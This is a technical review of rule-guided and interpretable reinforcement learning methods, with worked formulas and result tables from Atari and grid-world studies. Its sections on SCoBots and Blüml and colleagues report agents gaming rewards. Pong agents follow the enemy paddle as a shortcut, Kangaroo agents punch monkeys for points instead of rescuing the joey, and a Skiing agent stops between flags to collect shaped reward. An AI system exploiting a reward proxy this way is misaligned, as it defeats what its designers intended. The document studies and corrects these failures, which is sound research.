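The OfficeWorld rules come from ISA, a system described in *Induction and Exploitation of Subgoal Automata for Reinforcement Learning* (Furelos-Blanco, Law and colleagues, 2020). ISA learns the order of a task's subgoals as an automaton, a diagram whose arrows show which events move the task to its next stage. Whenever the agent's experience contradicts the current automaton, an inductive logic programming system builds a new one with as few stages as possible. Under the rules for the coffee task, the agent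 fetches the coffee if it doesn't have it and takes it to the office if it does, in both cases only if no decoration is in the way. Agents with learned automata earned about as much reward as agents with handwritten ones.

### Two ways to guide a DQN

At each step, SR-DQN works out which actions the rules recommend and gives every action a a weight:

w(a) = ρ if the rules recommend a, and 1 − ρ otherwise

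Here ρ is the designer's confidence in the rules, which was 0.8 in the experiments. A DQN usually explores with probability ε by taking a random action, with equal chances for all of them. SR-DQN makes the chances proportional to the weights. The rest of the time, the agent exploits what it has learned. SR-DQN then multiplies each Q-value by

k(a) = 1 + ε · w(a)

and takes the action with the highest result. Since ε starts at 1 and falls during training, the rules gradually lose influence.

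Suppose the agent is facing a key that matches the door. It has five actions, and the rules recommend only picking up the key. The weights are 0.8 for that action and 0.2 for each of the other four, for a total of 1.6. An exploring agent therefore picks up the key with probability 0.8 / 1.6 = 0.5, compared with 0.2 for a plain DQN.

Now suppose the agent exploits, and the network rates picking up the key at 0.50 and moving forward at 0.60. With ε = 0.5, the rescaled values are

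- 0.50 × 1.4 = 0.70 for picking up the key
- 0.60 × 1.1 = 0.66 for moving forward

so the agent picks up the key. With ε = 0.3, the values are 0.62 and 0.636, and the agent moves forward. (If the program first scaled the weights to add up to 1, as it does for exploration, the rules would have less influence.)

The formulas work as intended only if ρ is above 0.5 and the Q-values are positive. With ρ = 0.5, all actions have the same weight and the rules have no effect. Below 0.5, the agent favours the actions that the rules do not recommend. If a Q-value is negative, a larger factor lowers it further. DoorKey and OfficeWorld give no negative rewards, but a game with penalties, such as Flappy Bird, would need a different formula.

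### Results with DQN

Veronese and colleagues compared SR-DQN with a plain DQN and with a DQN that used a reward machine, an automaton that gives extra rewards for progress through the subgoals. They ran each method with five random seeds. They tuned the plain DQN on easy tasks and kept its settings for the harder ones.

In OfficeWorld, SR-DQN reached the highest average return in both harder tasks. In an 8-by-8 DoorKey grid with one key, all three methods performed similarly. With two or four keys, SR-DQN earned more than twice the return of the plain DQN. On a 16-by-16 grid, it was the only method with an acceptable return for both one and two keys. Veronese and colleagues left out the 16-by-16 grid with four keys because every method did poorly there. Reasoning with the rules increased training time by 1.3% to 5%.

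An ablation in the 8-by-8 grid with four keys showed that rescaling the Q-values accounted for most of the gain. Guided exploration alone gave a smaller improvement but a faster start. Performance also fell significantly when ε dropped sooner or to a lower final value. Veronese and colleagues attribute this to the weaker influence of the rules, but ε also sets how often the agent explores, so the test does not separate the two effects.

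In the DoorKey experiments, ε stopped falling at 0.3. At that value, the rules can still overturn a lead of up to 17% in the network's Q-values, so the guidance never disappeared during training. A person who reads the rules therefore knows which actions get a bonus, but also needs the Q-values to work out which action the agent takes.

### When the easy task's rules mislead

Veronese and colleagues call their rules partial and say that the method tolerates inaccuracy. In the new tasks, some of the rules are misleading as well as incomplete. The coffee rules don't cover mail, and they direct an agent with coffee to the office. In the task that requires both items, this is poor advice until the agent also has the mail.

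The DoorKey rules changed meaning between DERRL and SR-DQN. In DERRL, the action "pick" includes walking to the key, but in SR-DQN, "pickup" is a single action that works only directly in front of a key. If the program counts every visible key as present, the rule recommends "pickup" even when the key is too far away for it to work, and no rule recommends walking towards the key.

The origin of the colour condition is also unclear. Veronese and colleagues write that the rules came from a 5-by-5 grid with one door and one key. If the key always fits the door there, an agent cannot learn from experience that colour matters. However, Hazra and De Raedt describe a room with keys of several colours.

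### Two versions for PPO

*Sample-efficient Neuro-symbolic Proximal Policy Optimization*, from the same university, uses rules of this kind in two ways. The first version, H-PPO-Product, changes the probabilities with which the agent chooses its actions during training. It multiplies the network's probability for each recommended action by

m = 1 + λ · εₜ

and rescales all the probabilities to add up to 1. λ, at most 1, is the designer's trust in the rules, and εₜ falls to 0 during training. Suppose the network would pick up a key with probability 0.2, the rules recommend it, and λ and εₜ are both 1. The product is 0.4, the other actions still add up to 0.8, and the new probability is 0.4 / 1.2, or about 0.33.

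The calculation resembles that of a probabilistic logic shield, but no factor is 0, so the rules cannot forbid any action. They can at most double an action's odds, whereas KoGuN's rules could change them far more at the start of training. If the network gives a good action a probability near 0, H-PPO-Product will still rarely choose it.

H-PPO-SymLoss changes the training objective, not how actions are chosen. It builds a reference policy by giving each recommended action the weight η and every other action 1 − η, then scaling the weights to add up to 1. It then adds a second term to the objective, which has the same form as PPO's main formula but uses the reference policy in place of the previous policy.

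With η = 0.8 and one recommended action out of five, the reference probabilities are 0.5 for that action and 0.125 for each of the others. If an action turns out well, the added term favours raising its probability only up to 1.2 times the reference value, which is 0.6 for the recommended action and 0.15 for any other. The ordinary PPO term can still raise it further.

Both terms depend on the advantage, so the added term has almost no effect if the agent never reaches the goal and gets no reward. H-PPO-Product can help such an agent because it changes which actions the agent tries.

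The experiments covered DoorKey, OfficeWorld and WaterWorld. In WaterWorld, the agent steers a ball into moving balls of different colours in a prescribed order. The baselines were plain PPO and PPO with a reward machine. The paper reports its results as learning curves, without the number of seeds.

| Task | H-PPO-Product | H-PPO-SymLoss |
|---|---|---|
| DoorKey, 8×8, two or four keys | High return, fastest start | Same return, reached more slowly |
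| DoorKey, 16×16, four keys | Near-optimal, the only method to achieve this | Not near-optimal |
| OfficeWorld, coffee and mail | Fastest start, levels off slightly above 0.65 | Slow start, highest final return |
| OfficeWorld, three rooms | Fastest start, levels off lower | Slow start, highest final return |
| WaterWorld, two colour sequences | Highest return, close to 0.6 | Worse than plain PPO |
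| WaterWorld, three colour sequences | Highest return | Not effective |

In the WaterWorld tasks, the rules covered only the first sequence, red and then green, and the agent had to discover the others. H-PPO-Product still benefited from these incomplete rules, but with two sequences, H-PPO-SymLoss did worse than PPO without rules. The paper suggests that changing the objective early in training may have restricted exploration too much.

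In the coffee-and-mail task, the early advice to go to the office may have held H-PPO-Product back, but this cannot fully explain the pattern, which also appeared in the three-room task, where the rules covered all three rooms. The paper describes its methods as effective with imperfect knowledge, but it includes no test of deliberately false rules like the one Silva and Gombolay ran with their expert trees.

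In the main experiments, the influence of the rules falls to 0 in both versions, so the finished network acts alone, as it does with the acceleration rules in rule-interposing learning. Keeping a little of that influence in H-PPO-Product tended to improve stability and final performance in the hardest tasks.

### Extracting rules during training

In *Online inductive learning from answer sets for efficient reinforcement learning exploration* (2025), Veronese, Meli and Farinelli had already tried a method that doesn't use a separate easy task. After each batch of experience, their program learns rules that approximate the agent's current policy and uses them to guide exploration.

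HRL-ID goes further by using the extracted rules to choose the agent's subgoals. Zhang, Zeng and colleagues presented it in *Deduction with Induction* at IJCAI 2025. Two of them, Haodi Zhang and Fangzhen Lin, had also worked on rule-interposing learning.

HRL-ID extracts rules much like an earlier system, NSRL, which Ma, Zhuang and colleagues (2021) introduced in *Learning Symbolic Rules for Interpretable Deep Reinforcement Learning*. NSRL represents each relation between objects as a table of zeros and ones. If the agent is at the right ladder, the "is at" table has a 1 for the agent and the ladder. If a path leads from the ladder to the skull, the "path exists" table has a 1 for the ladder and the skull. Multiplying the tables as matrices chains the two relations and gives a 1 for the agent and the skull, because the ladder connects them. A neural network learns how much weight to give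 each relation at each step of a chain. The chains with the highest weights become rules, such as "move to the skull if you are at the right ladder and a path leads from there to the skull".

In HRL-ID, the program chooses each subgoal by checking the rules in order and using the first one whose conditions hold. If none applies, a high-level network chooses or the agent explores at random. A low-level network then carries out the subgoal. The program also tracks how often the agent completes each subgoal. When a success rate changes by more than a set threshold, the program replaces the old rules with a new set extracted from the stored game states.

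Zhang and colleagues tested HRL-ID on three Atari games:

- In Montezuma's Revenge, the agent had to fetch the key and return. No method earned much in the first 200,000 steps. HRL-ID then improved faster than NSRL and hDQN, while DQN and A2C made hardly any progress.
- In Kangaroo, the agent had to collect three items worth 100 points each. HRL-ID outperformed hDQN and NSRL from the start. DQN and A2C did better at first, probably because HRL-ID concentrated on the items and ignored other sources of points, such as attacking enemies.
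- In Adventure, the learning curves were similar, with a small early lead for HRL-ID.

The paper shows these results only as curves and doesn't state the number of runs, so the size and reliability of the gains are uncertain.

The extracted rules are short enough to read, but some explain little. Under one rule for Montezuma's Revenge, the agent moves to the key if it does not have the key. If the program checks the rules in the order the paper prints them, this rule always applies until the agent has the key, and the rule about the skull is not used before then. A rule for Kangaroo has the condition "WithObject(kangaroo, lowLadder)". In NSRL, WithObject means possession, so the rule literally requires the kangaroo to be carrying a ladder.

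Ma and colleagues warned that rules extracted by NSRL "are not always true and need to be selected by a human". HRL-ID uses its rules during training without such a check. A bad rule can therefore mislead the agent until a change in the success rate triggers a new extraction.

HRL-ID can also transfer a rule from one game to another. It replaces "key" with the general term "collection", and in Kangaroo it replaces "collection" with "apple". Agents with transferred rules learned at the same pace as NSRL at first and then overtook it. Zhang and colleagues focused on items to collect because they considered these the easiest to generalise, and they say that what to generalise must be chosen carefully.

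### Finding and repairing a policy's weaknesses

*Rule-Guided Reinforcement Learning Policy Evaluation and Improvement* (Tappler, Lopez-Miguel and colleagues, 2025) presents LEGIBLE, a method that learns rules from a trained policy. LEGIBLE records 600 episodes and uses a rule-learning algorithm to find patterns in the agent's choices, favouring conditions that a separate explanation tool identifies as having influenced those choices. Positive rules describe when the agent takes an action, and negative rules describe when it avoids one. LEGIBLE keeps only rules that are at least 90% accurate and apply in at least 1% of situations.

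LEGIBLE next uses symmetry to derive new rules from the learned ones. In Pac-Man, a trained agent may have learned not to go north when a wall is there. The same should hold for the other three directions, so LEGIBLE rotates the rule in steps of 90 degrees. In driving tasks, it turns rules about changing to the left lane into rules about changing to the right, and rules about one nearby vehicle into rules about others.

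LEGIBLE then runs the policy while enforcing each generalised set of rules. If the reward rises significantly, the agent had learned something useful in one situation but failed to apply it in similar ones. In two Pac-Man levels, for example, the reward rose when the rules stopped the agents from walking into walls in directions without food. The agents had learned only narrower versions of this rule for some directions.

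Tappler and colleagues tested DQN policies in six Pac-Man levels and five driving environments, with five trained policies for each. In Pac-Man, between 8% and 16% of the generalised rule sets revealed a weakness, compared with at most 4% of randomly generated ones. But in three of the driving environments, random rules revealed more weaknesses. In the basic highway task, 14% of random rule sets revealed a weakness, compared with 5% of generalised ones. With a significance threshold of 0.05, a few percent of useless rule sets would pass by chance, so the 5% is weak evidence of real weaknesses.

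LEGIBLE repairs a policy by combining successful rule sets, keeping each addition only if the measured reward rises. The table shows average rewards for five of the environments.

| Environment | Original policy | With rules | Trained twice as long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pac-Man, small | 1,023.6 | 1,268.9 | 1,018.4 |
| Pac-Man, original size | 1,590.5 | 2,013.6 | 1,552.4 |
| Highway, fast version | 48.1 | 193.8 | 74.3 |
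| Roundabout | 361.0 | 777.2 | 499.0 |
| Intersection | 11.5 | 12.7 | 11.7 |

The rules improved the average reward in all 11 environments, although only marginally at the intersection. The improvement was always larger than that from additional training. Like the safety rules in rule-interposing learning, these rules continue to apply, so the reason for each correction remains readable.

Mined rules can also help explain a policy without changing it. Tappler and colleagues noticed that PPO agents in Pac-Man often ran into dangerous ghosts. Rules from DQN and PPO policies mentioned ghosts about equally often, but in the small level, 60% of the DQN rules and only 21% of the PPO rules included a condition on whether a ghost was scared, and so safe to eat. This difference may explain why the PPO agents ran into dangerous ghosts. LEGIBLE could not repair these agents as easily, because enforcing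 rules does not work well for policies trained with PPO.

LEGIBLE's corrections remain outside the network. *Neural DNF-MT* (Baugh, Dickens and Russo, 2025) describes a model whose learned policy people can read and edit as rules, then convert back into a neural network.

### What people still supply

All of these systems start with some human knowledge. People no longer write the rules, but they still choose the rules' vocabulary and connect it to the environment.

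| System | What people supply |
|---|---|
| DERRL | Predicates such as "same colour", high-level actions, constraints against redundant conditions, a maximum number of rules per action |
| SR-DQN and the PPO versions | Predicates, a mapping from states to predicates and from symbolic actions to real ones, the confidence in the rules |
| HRL-ID | Objects, relations and subgoals, a symbolic description of each state, the general terms for transfer |
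| LEGIBLE | Named input features and the symmetries between them |

Veronese and colleagues assume that the predicates and mappings are known in advance, which they consider a much weaker requirement than a full description of the task or a symbolic planner. The mapping can still take a good deal of work. For example, "go to the coffee" is not an action in OfficeWorld, so someone has to specify when it means left, right, up or down.

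Ma and colleagues counted what NSRL and SDRL need for the first room of Montezuma's Revenge. Both used six locations. NSRL also needed six predicates, while SDRL needed five predicates and an action model. Learning the rules therefore saved the expert from writing that model, but it slowed training. NSRL needed about 1.8 million steps to reach the full score, roughly 0.3 million more than SDRL.

The extra predicate, "KeyToDoor", encodes the fact that the agent needs the key to open the door. One of NSRL's learned rules sends the agent to the door if it has the key and the key opens the door. The agent learned to use this connection, but a person had already supplied it, so the example is relevant to the objection that supplying the knowledge presupposes the solution.

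People also decide what form the rules can take. Some earlier systems used templates that allowed only two conditions per rule. NSRL has no such templates, but its matrix method can only produce chains, in which each condition starts from the object where the last one ended.

Much of the knowledge in LEGIBLE is in the features. The Pac-Man agent receives up to 117 numbers instead of the screen image. These include the direction of the nearest food along a route that takes the walls into account. The agent can almost choose its move from that feature alone, and a rule that mentions it is readable because a programmer had already solved the route-finding problem.

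## Human-defined concepts and what they revealed in Pong

Designers can supply more neutral concepts, such as the distance between two objects, rather than a ready-made feature like the route to food in Pac-Man, and let the agent discover which ones matter. Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024) took this approach with SCoBots (successive concept bottleneck agents) in *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*. When they read the policy of an agent trained on Pong, they found a flaw that standard deep networks shared.

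### From objects to a decision tree

A concept bottleneck is a stage in a model that passes on only quantities with human names, so every later stage has to work from those. Earlier concept bottleneck models mostly classified images, using concepts about single objects, such as colour. Games also depend on how objects relate to each other, so SCoBots have two bottlenecks in a row:

1. A detector turns the screen into a list of objects. Each has a class (such as "ball"), a current and a previous position, a size, a colour and sometimes an orientation.
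2. Fixed functions compute relations from this list, such as distance, speed and the point where one object will cross another's path. People choose the functions and the objects they apply to.
3. A small neural network with two layers of 64 units, trained with PPO, chooses an action from these numbers.
4. A program distils the network into a decision tree that people can read.

In Pong, two players hit a ball back and forth with paddles that move up and down. Suppose the agent's paddle is at height 100, and the ball is at 120 and was at 116 one step earlier. The functions return a vertical distance of 20 and a vertical speed of 4. Training then determines whether and how the agent uses these numbers. In the game Skiing, for example, one branch of a learned tree steers right if the left flag is more than 15 pixels away horizontally.

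Delfosse and colleagues assumed that a working object detector already existed. In their main experiments, they took the objects from OCAtari, which reads them from the game's memory, so the scores don't reflect the mistakes a real vision system would make.

### Scores in nine games

The comparison covered nine Atari games, with three training runs per agent and 20 million frames of training. The researchers trimmed the "guided" agents' vocabulary for each game and, in some games, gave these agents extra rewards. The neural agents learned from screen images.

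| Game | SCoBots | Guided SCoBots | Neural agents | Human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 5,080 | 5,043 | 2,127 | 8,503 |
| Bowling | 106.6 | 137.4 | 102.2 | 160.7 |
| Boxing | 97.1 | 69.0 | 90.3 | 4.3 |
| Freeway | 32.8 | 32.9 | 33.6 | 29.6 |
| Kangaroo | 2,777 | 4,050 | 790 | 3,035 |
| Pong | 17.2 | 17.5 | 16.4 | 14.6 |
| Seaquest | 1,055 | 2,411 | 837 | 20,182 |
| Skiing | −23,004 | −6,530 | −23,004 | −4,336 |
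| Tennis | 2.4 | 0.0 | −0.9 | −8.3 |

Unguided SCoBots matched or beat the neural agents in every game except Freeway, where they scored slightly lower. Some of the leads, such as those in Bowling and Pong, are within the error margins. The neural agents were also weak in some games, such as Kangaroo, where they scored 790. The researchers' own neural agents reached 13,297 in an older version of the environment with different training settings. The results show that a bottleneck need not reduce performance under these conditions, but they don't show that SCoBots would match the best deep agents.

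The scores are probably for the small networks rather than the trees, because the described procedure tests the best version saved during training. A distilled tree can perform worse than its source, as can an ordinary tree converted from a soft one.

Removing concepts can also lower an agent's score. In Boxing, the guided agent no longer received previous positions or speeds, which may explain why its score fell from 97.1 to 69.0.

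### The agent that watched its opponent

The Pong agent scored 17.2, close to the maximum of 21, which gave no reason for concern. But when Delfosse and colleagues followed a decision through the tree, they found that it depended on the vertical distance between the agent's paddle and the enemy's, so the agent was at least partly ignoring the ball.

Delfosse and colleagues then found that the game programs the enemy to follow the ball's height with a small delay. They let a random agent play for 100,000 frames, recorded both positions every ten frames, and found a 99.6% correlation between the two heights. If the ball's height varies evenly over the 156 pixels that a paddle can cover, a linear prediction from the enemy's height would typically be off by about 4 pixels. The paddle is 16 pixels high, so an agent that lines up with the enemy will usually hit the ball. They suggest that the enemy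 may have been a more reliable signal than the ball, because the ball sometimes flickers on the screen.

Nothing in training penalised this shortcut, because the enemy was always visible and always followed the ball. To test how much the agents relied on it, the researchers made the enemy invisible but let it keep playing. The ball behaved as before, so a player watching the ball would have had no difficulty. SCoBots and neural PPO agents fell to the level of random play, which scores −20.7, and a DQN agent failed in the same way.

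Importance maps, the usual tool for explaining neural agents, had not revealed the problem. They highlight the parts of the screen that influence a decision, but don't show how the agent uses each object. In Pong, they had marked the ball and both paddles, so the agent seemed to be playing sensibly.

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025) tested a second change. They overwrote the enemy's position in the game's memory so that the enemy stayed visible but stood still while the ball travelled towards the agent. The table gives typical scores for six deep agents trained on the original game.

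| Agent | Original Pong | Enemy stands still |
|---|---|---|
| DQN | 19 | −15 |
| C51 (a DQN variant) | 5 | −13 |
| M-DQN (a DQN variant) | 20 | −16 |
| i-DQN (a DQN variant) | 19 | −18 |
| PPO | 18 | −15 |
| IMPALA (a large-scale policy-training method) | 9 | 6 |

Five of the six went from winning to losing heavily. IMPALA's small drop is within the margin of error, so the shortcut is common but not inevitable. Blüml and colleagues asked more than 120 people to practise one of 15 games for 10 to 15 minutes and then play a modified version. People did better after the change in 13 of the 15 games, including Pong, so the modified Pong was not simply harder.

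### Removing the enemy from the vocabulary

To correct the SCoBot, Delfosse and colleagues removed the enemy from the list of objects and trained the agent again, a step they call concept pruning. The new agent scored 17.5 in normal Pong, about the same as before, and could also play with the enemy hidden.

The second result follows from the first, because an agent that never receives the enemy's position gets the same input whether or not the enemy is visible. The normal score is more informative because it shows that the ball and the agent's own paddle are enough to play well. The neural agents could therefore have learned to play without the shortcut, but their designers had no equivalent list from which to delete the enemy.

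A different correction kept the enemy in the vocabulary and added a penalty for vertical distance between the agent's paddle and the ball. Delfosse and colleagues introduced the penalty mainly to speed up learning, since an untrained agent wins a point only about once in 2,200 steps. With the penalty, it won one about every 820 steps, and the trained agents did not rely on the enemy.

### What the vocabulary made visible

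Nobody had written a rule about following the enemy, and the researchers did not know beforehand that the enemy follows the ball. They learned this by reading the policy. This is a stronger result than finding that an agent obeys its designer's rules, and it partly answers the objection that interpretability is limited by the supplied knowledge.

The discovery still depended on the vocabulary, which included the enemy's position and its distance from the agent's paddle. If the researchers had left the enemy out from the start as irrelevant, the SCoBot would have learned to follow the ball. It would have been a better agent, but its tree would have given them no reason to suspect that the neural networks relied on the enemy.

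A SCoBot can only use concepts in its vocabulary, which limits the shortcuts it can learn. A network that sees the whole screen can also exploit patterns that nobody has named. In Pong, both kinds of agent happened to use the same cue, but establishing this required the hidden-enemy test. The tree showed that the SCoBot followed the enemy, but a person had to notice that this made little sense.

### Kangaroo and Skiing

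In Kangaroo, a mother kangaroo is supposed to climb to the top floor and rescue her joey from monkeys. Punching monkeys on the bottom floor earns more points than the rescue, so agents tend to stay there and punch. This reward hacking results from how the game awards points, not from the agent's concepts.

The scores reported by Blüml and colleagues show how completely deep agents depend on this tactic. All six deep agents scored between 6,244 and 14,269 in the original Kangaroo, but none scored above 81 in a version without monkeys or falling coconuts, where the way to the joey is safe. In *JAXtari*, Delfosse, Emunds and colleagues (2026) rebuilt more than 45 Atari games from scratch, and agents found the same shortcut in the new Kangaroo.

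Delfosse and colleagues dealt with the problem in SCoBots by adding a reward for progress towards the joey. The agent receives this reward for moving up, and for moving left on some floors and right on the others. The guided agents completed the level far more often than unguided SCoBots, while the neural agents never completed it. The average score rose from 2,777 to 4,050. But this correction gives the agent much more than a vocabulary of concepts, because the reward describes the route to the joey.

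Rewards built from concepts can be hacked too. In Skiing, the researchers rewarded the agent for approaching the next pair of flags, and it learned to stop between them. After they added a reward for speed, the resulting agent's score was about 83% of the way from a random player's to a human's.

### How far the correction generalises

Blüml and colleagues tested several types of agent on altered versions of 17 Atari games. SCoBots had the smallest overall loss in performance, about 20% on a scale based on expert human scores. In a closer comparison of 15 games, they lost less than 30% in nine. Colour changes had little effect on agents that receive a list of objects, but most gameplay changes still caused large losses. Readable concepts make it possible to find an agent's shortcuts, but someone has to look for them in each game.

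### Learning what "left of" means

Distance has an obvious formula, but how to define other relations depends on the game. In Kangaroo, being "left of the ladder" is useful only if the player is on the same floor. In Seaquest, where a submarine rescues divers, "left of the diver" can apply at any depth. So designers usually write a separate definition for each game.

In *GRAIL* (Shindo, Rößler and colleagues, 2026), the agent learns these definitions. GRAIL extends BlendRL, which mixes the action probabilities of a neural network with those of logical rules, such as "go right if the player is left of a ladder". For each relation, such as "left of", a function returns a degree of truth, as in a fuzzy rule. GRAIL replaces BlendRL's human-written functions with small neural networks.

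Each of these networks receives only two numbers, the horizontal and vertical offsets between two objects as fractions of the screen's width and height. A player 40 pixels to the left of a ladder on a 160-pixel-wide screen has a horizontal offset of −0.25. The relation therefore stays the same if both objects move together.

Reward alone might not produce the intended meanings, since an agent could, for example, swap "left" and "right". A language model therefore writes a short program with a generic definition of each relation. During training, GRAIL compares the learned and generic definitions at 49 × 49 offsets and adds a penalty for disagreement:

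total loss = task loss + c · (1 − d · t/T) · disagreement

Here c sets the strength of the penalty, t/T is the share of training completed, and d determines how far the penalty fades. With c = 0.3 and d = 1, the penalty's weight is 0.3 at the start, 0.15 halfway through and 0 at the end.

Training has two stages because the agent can't judge a rule until its terms have meaning, and the terms receive feedback only through the rules. In the first stage, the agent learns the relations in a simplified game without enemies, using only the rules. The relations then stay fixed while the neural network and the mixing component train in the full game.

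### GRAIL's results

The table shows average returns in the simplified games, over three training runs.

| Source of the definitions | Kangaroo | Seaquest |
|---|---|---|
| None (neural network only) | 1,045 | 453 |
| Written by experts | 3,683 | 983 |
| Written by GPT-4o, unchanged | 1,112 | 783 |
| Written by Claude, unchanged | 910 | 559 |
| Learned from reward alone | 1,280 | 953 |
| GRAIL with GPT-4o | 3,540 | 874 |
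| GRAIL with Claude | 3,625 | 981 |

GRAIL came close to the expert definitions in both games. In Kangaroo, it needed both the reward and the language model's definition, because either alone gave poor results. In Seaquest, the reward alone was almost enough. Shindo and colleagues tried four values of c and reported the best, which favours GRAIL somewhat.

Results on the full games were more mixed. In Kangaroo, GRAIL with Claude had the highest return, 8,155, but reached the joey only 0.79 times per game, compared with 3.48 times with the expert definitions. In Seaquest, the agent using the expert definitions had the highest return, 4,706, but never rescued all six divers. Only GRAIL did, about once per game with GPT-4o's definitions.

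### Do the learned meanings match human ones?

Each relation depends on only two numbers, so a heatmap can show its entire meaning even though the network's weights are unreadable. Shindo and colleagues compared such heatmaps by eye and report no measure of how closely the learned relations agree with the expert ones.

In Kangaroo, the best run learned "left of ladder" as a horizontal band along the same floor as the ladder, much like the expert definition. In Skiing, "left of flag" came to mean left of the flag and slightly uphill from it. This makes sense because a skier has to steer before reaching the flag, but someone who read only the rule would not guess it.

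Other relations were wrong. Some versions of "left of ladder" responded to a ladder on a different floor. "On ladder" was biased towards the top floor even for ladders further down, probably because reaching the top earns such a large reward. Shindo and colleagues say that these errors typically appear when c is too low. But in Kangaroo, performance also improved as the learned relations moved away from the language model's definitions, so a designer can't simply enforce the generic meaning. The wording of a rule stays the same whether the change in meaning is a useful adaptation or an error.

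GRAIL automates only the meanings of the relations. People or language models still supply the list of relations and the rules that use them, and OCAtari supplies the objects.

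## Rules written by a language model for choosing skills

In GRAIL, Shindo and colleagues used a language model to define the terms of existing rules. *Interpretable Meta-Policies for Neural Decision Making* (Emunds, Blüml and colleagues, 2026) describes NEXUS, a system in which a language model also drafts the rules. NEXUS uses these rules to choose among skills, such as fighting enemies or rescuing divers, and neural networks carry out the skills. SDRL divides the work similarly, but NEXUS has no planner and chooses a skill at every step.

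### From the game manual to a set of skills

Emunds and colleagues gave GPT-4o the manual of an Atari game and a list of the variables that describe the objects on the screen. GPT-4o proposed four skills and a reward function for each, and then wrote a function that chooses a skill from the current state. The researchers edited these drafts before training. Their final agent for Seaquest, the submarine game, has three skills:

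- Fighting enemies earns 1 point whenever the game score rises and loses 1 point for each lost life.
- Rescuing divers earns a reward when the number of divers on board rises.
- Surfacing earns 0.1 points for refilling the oxygen.

Each skill has its own Q-network, trained with PQN (parallelised Q-networks), a variant of DQN that plays many copies of the game at once instead of storing past experience. Q-learning can learn from actions that another policy chose, so all the skills learn from every step. For example, if the submarine picks up a diver during a fight, the rescue network learns from that too.

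Separate networks were important. Emunds and colleagues also trained single PQN networks on the same skill rewards, which they combined in three ways. These agents learned individual skills but could not coordinate them, and they performed far worse than NEXUS.

### Low oxygen with an enemy nearby

NEXUS comes in three versions, which differ in how they choose a skill. In the neural version, a learned Q-function estimates how many game points each skill will lead to and picks the highest. In the symbolic version, rules make the whole choice. For Seaquest, the program checks them in this order:

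1. If the oxygen is low or all the divers are on board, surface.
2. If an enemy is close, fight.
3. If a diver is available, rescue divers.
4. Otherwise, fight.

In the mixed version, which Emunds and colleagues call neuro-symbolic, rules determine which skills are allowed and a Q-function chooses among them. The rules always allow fighting. They allow rescuing if a diver is available, and surfacing if the oxygen is low or all the divers are on board.

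Suppose the oxygen is low, an enemy is near and no diver is available. The learned Q-function rates rescuing at 16, fighting at 15 and surfacing at 12.

| Version | Skills it can choose | Who or what decides | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural | All three | Q-function | Rescue |
| Symbolic | Surface | Rule 1 | Surface |
| Mixed | Fight, surface | Q-function | Fight |

Only the symbolic version fully explains its choice. In the mixed version, a reader can see why the agent did not look for divers, but not why it fought instead of surfacing. The low-oxygen rule allows surfacing but does not require it, so the agent could keep fighting until it runs out of air.

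Such open choices are common. In Seaquest, the mixed agent spent 20% of its steps rescuing divers, which was 30% of the steps in which rescuing was allowed, so rescuing was allowed in about two-thirds of all steps. Since fighting is always allowed, the Q-function chose between at least two skills in those steps, and the rules alone determined at most about a third of the decisions.

The Q-function's choices also matter for performance. When Emunds and colleagues replaced them with random choices among the permitted skills, the agent did noticeably worse, especially in Seaquest.

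### Logic rules for single actions

Emunds and colleagues compare the complexity of their rules with that of NUDGE's rules, which choose individual game actions. Delfosse, Dhami and colleagues (2023) introduced NUDGE in *Interpretable and Explainable Logical Policies via Neurally Guided Symbolic Abstraction*. One of its rules for Seaquest amounts to "fire left if a visible enemy is at the same depth and to the left, and the submarine is facing left".

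NUDGE gives each condition a degree of truth based on the positions of the objects. It multiplies the values of a rule's conditions, then multiplies the result by the rule's learned weight. If several rules recommend the same action, NUDGE combines their values with a smooth version of the maximum. A softmax then turns the values for each action into probabilities. For example, suppose the conditions for firing multiply to 0.9, and "oxygen is low", the condition for going up, has the value 0.8. With equal weights, the agent is slightly more likely to fire than to go up. If the firing rule had half the weight of the oxygen rule, the agent would be more likely to go up.

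NUDGE finds rules by starting with short ones and adding one condition at a time, keeping those that agree best with a trained neural network. Reinforcement learning then sets the rules' weights. In Loot, a game about keys and chests, setting all the weights to 1 reduced the average return from 5.66 to 0.51, about the level of random play. A person therefore needs to read the weights as well as the rules to know the policy.

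An engineer can edit such rules without retraining the agent. In one game, the agent controls a fish that eats smaller fish and avoids bigger ones. In a variant, colour determines which fish are safe to eat. The researchers replaced the rules' size condition with a colour condition, and the agent scored 3.26, compared with −0.37 for an unmodified neural network. The labels on the rules need checking, because one printed rule is called "up to eat" but applies when the other fish is bigger than the agent.

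BlendRL, the system that GRAIL extends, combines rules of this kind with a neural network. Shindo, Delfosse and colleagues (2024), in *BlendRL*, calculate the probabilities of the actions as

π = β · π(network) + (1 − β) · π(rules)

where a second set of rules determines β in each state. In Seaquest, a nearby enemy counts in favour of the network with a weight of 0.98, while low oxygen counts in favour of the rules with a weight of only 0.02. With low oxygen and an enemy nearby, BlendRL therefore relies mainly on its network, whereas the symbolic version of NEXUS surfaces.

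### Counting the checks

Emunds and colleagues counted the rules and conditions in each Seaquest policy and estimated how many conditions a reader has to check for one decision.

| Policy | Rules | Conditions | Average checks per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| NUDGE | 16 | 46 | 23.56 |
| NEXUS, symbolic | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| NEXUS, mixed | 2 | 3 | 2.5 |

For NUDGE and the symbolic version, the average number of checks is based on a reader going down the list until a rule applies, with each rule equally likely to be the one that applies. The four outcomes of the symbolic version take 1, 3, 4 and 4 checks, so the average is 3. In NUDGE, the first rule takes 1 check and the last takes 46.

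But NUDGE weighs all the rules at once instead of stopping at the first one that applies. Following them in order would give a different policy. The agent would never dodge an enemy, because the four rules for firing and turning come before those for dodging, and one of the four applies whenever a visible enemy is at the submarine's depth. To work out NUDGE's decision exactly, a person needs all 46 conditions, although only 20 of them are distinct.

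The NEXUS count also leaves out the neural skills. NUDGE's rules lead to an action, such as "fire left", while the NEXUS rules lead only to a skill, such as "fight". To predict the next action, a person would have to work through a network with three layers of 64 units, which takes 8,192 multiplications for the connections between those layers alone. For the mixed version, the figure of 2.5 omits the Q-function that often determines the final choice.

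Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2025) propose a stricter comparison in *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs*. They measure two kinds of simulatability, using computing time for how hard it is to work out one decision and file size for how hard it is to read the whole policy. They first translate every policy into the same plain, step-by-step code, because otherwise the results depend on how someone programmed it. Without this translation, networks and trees of very different sizes looked almost equally complex in their tests.

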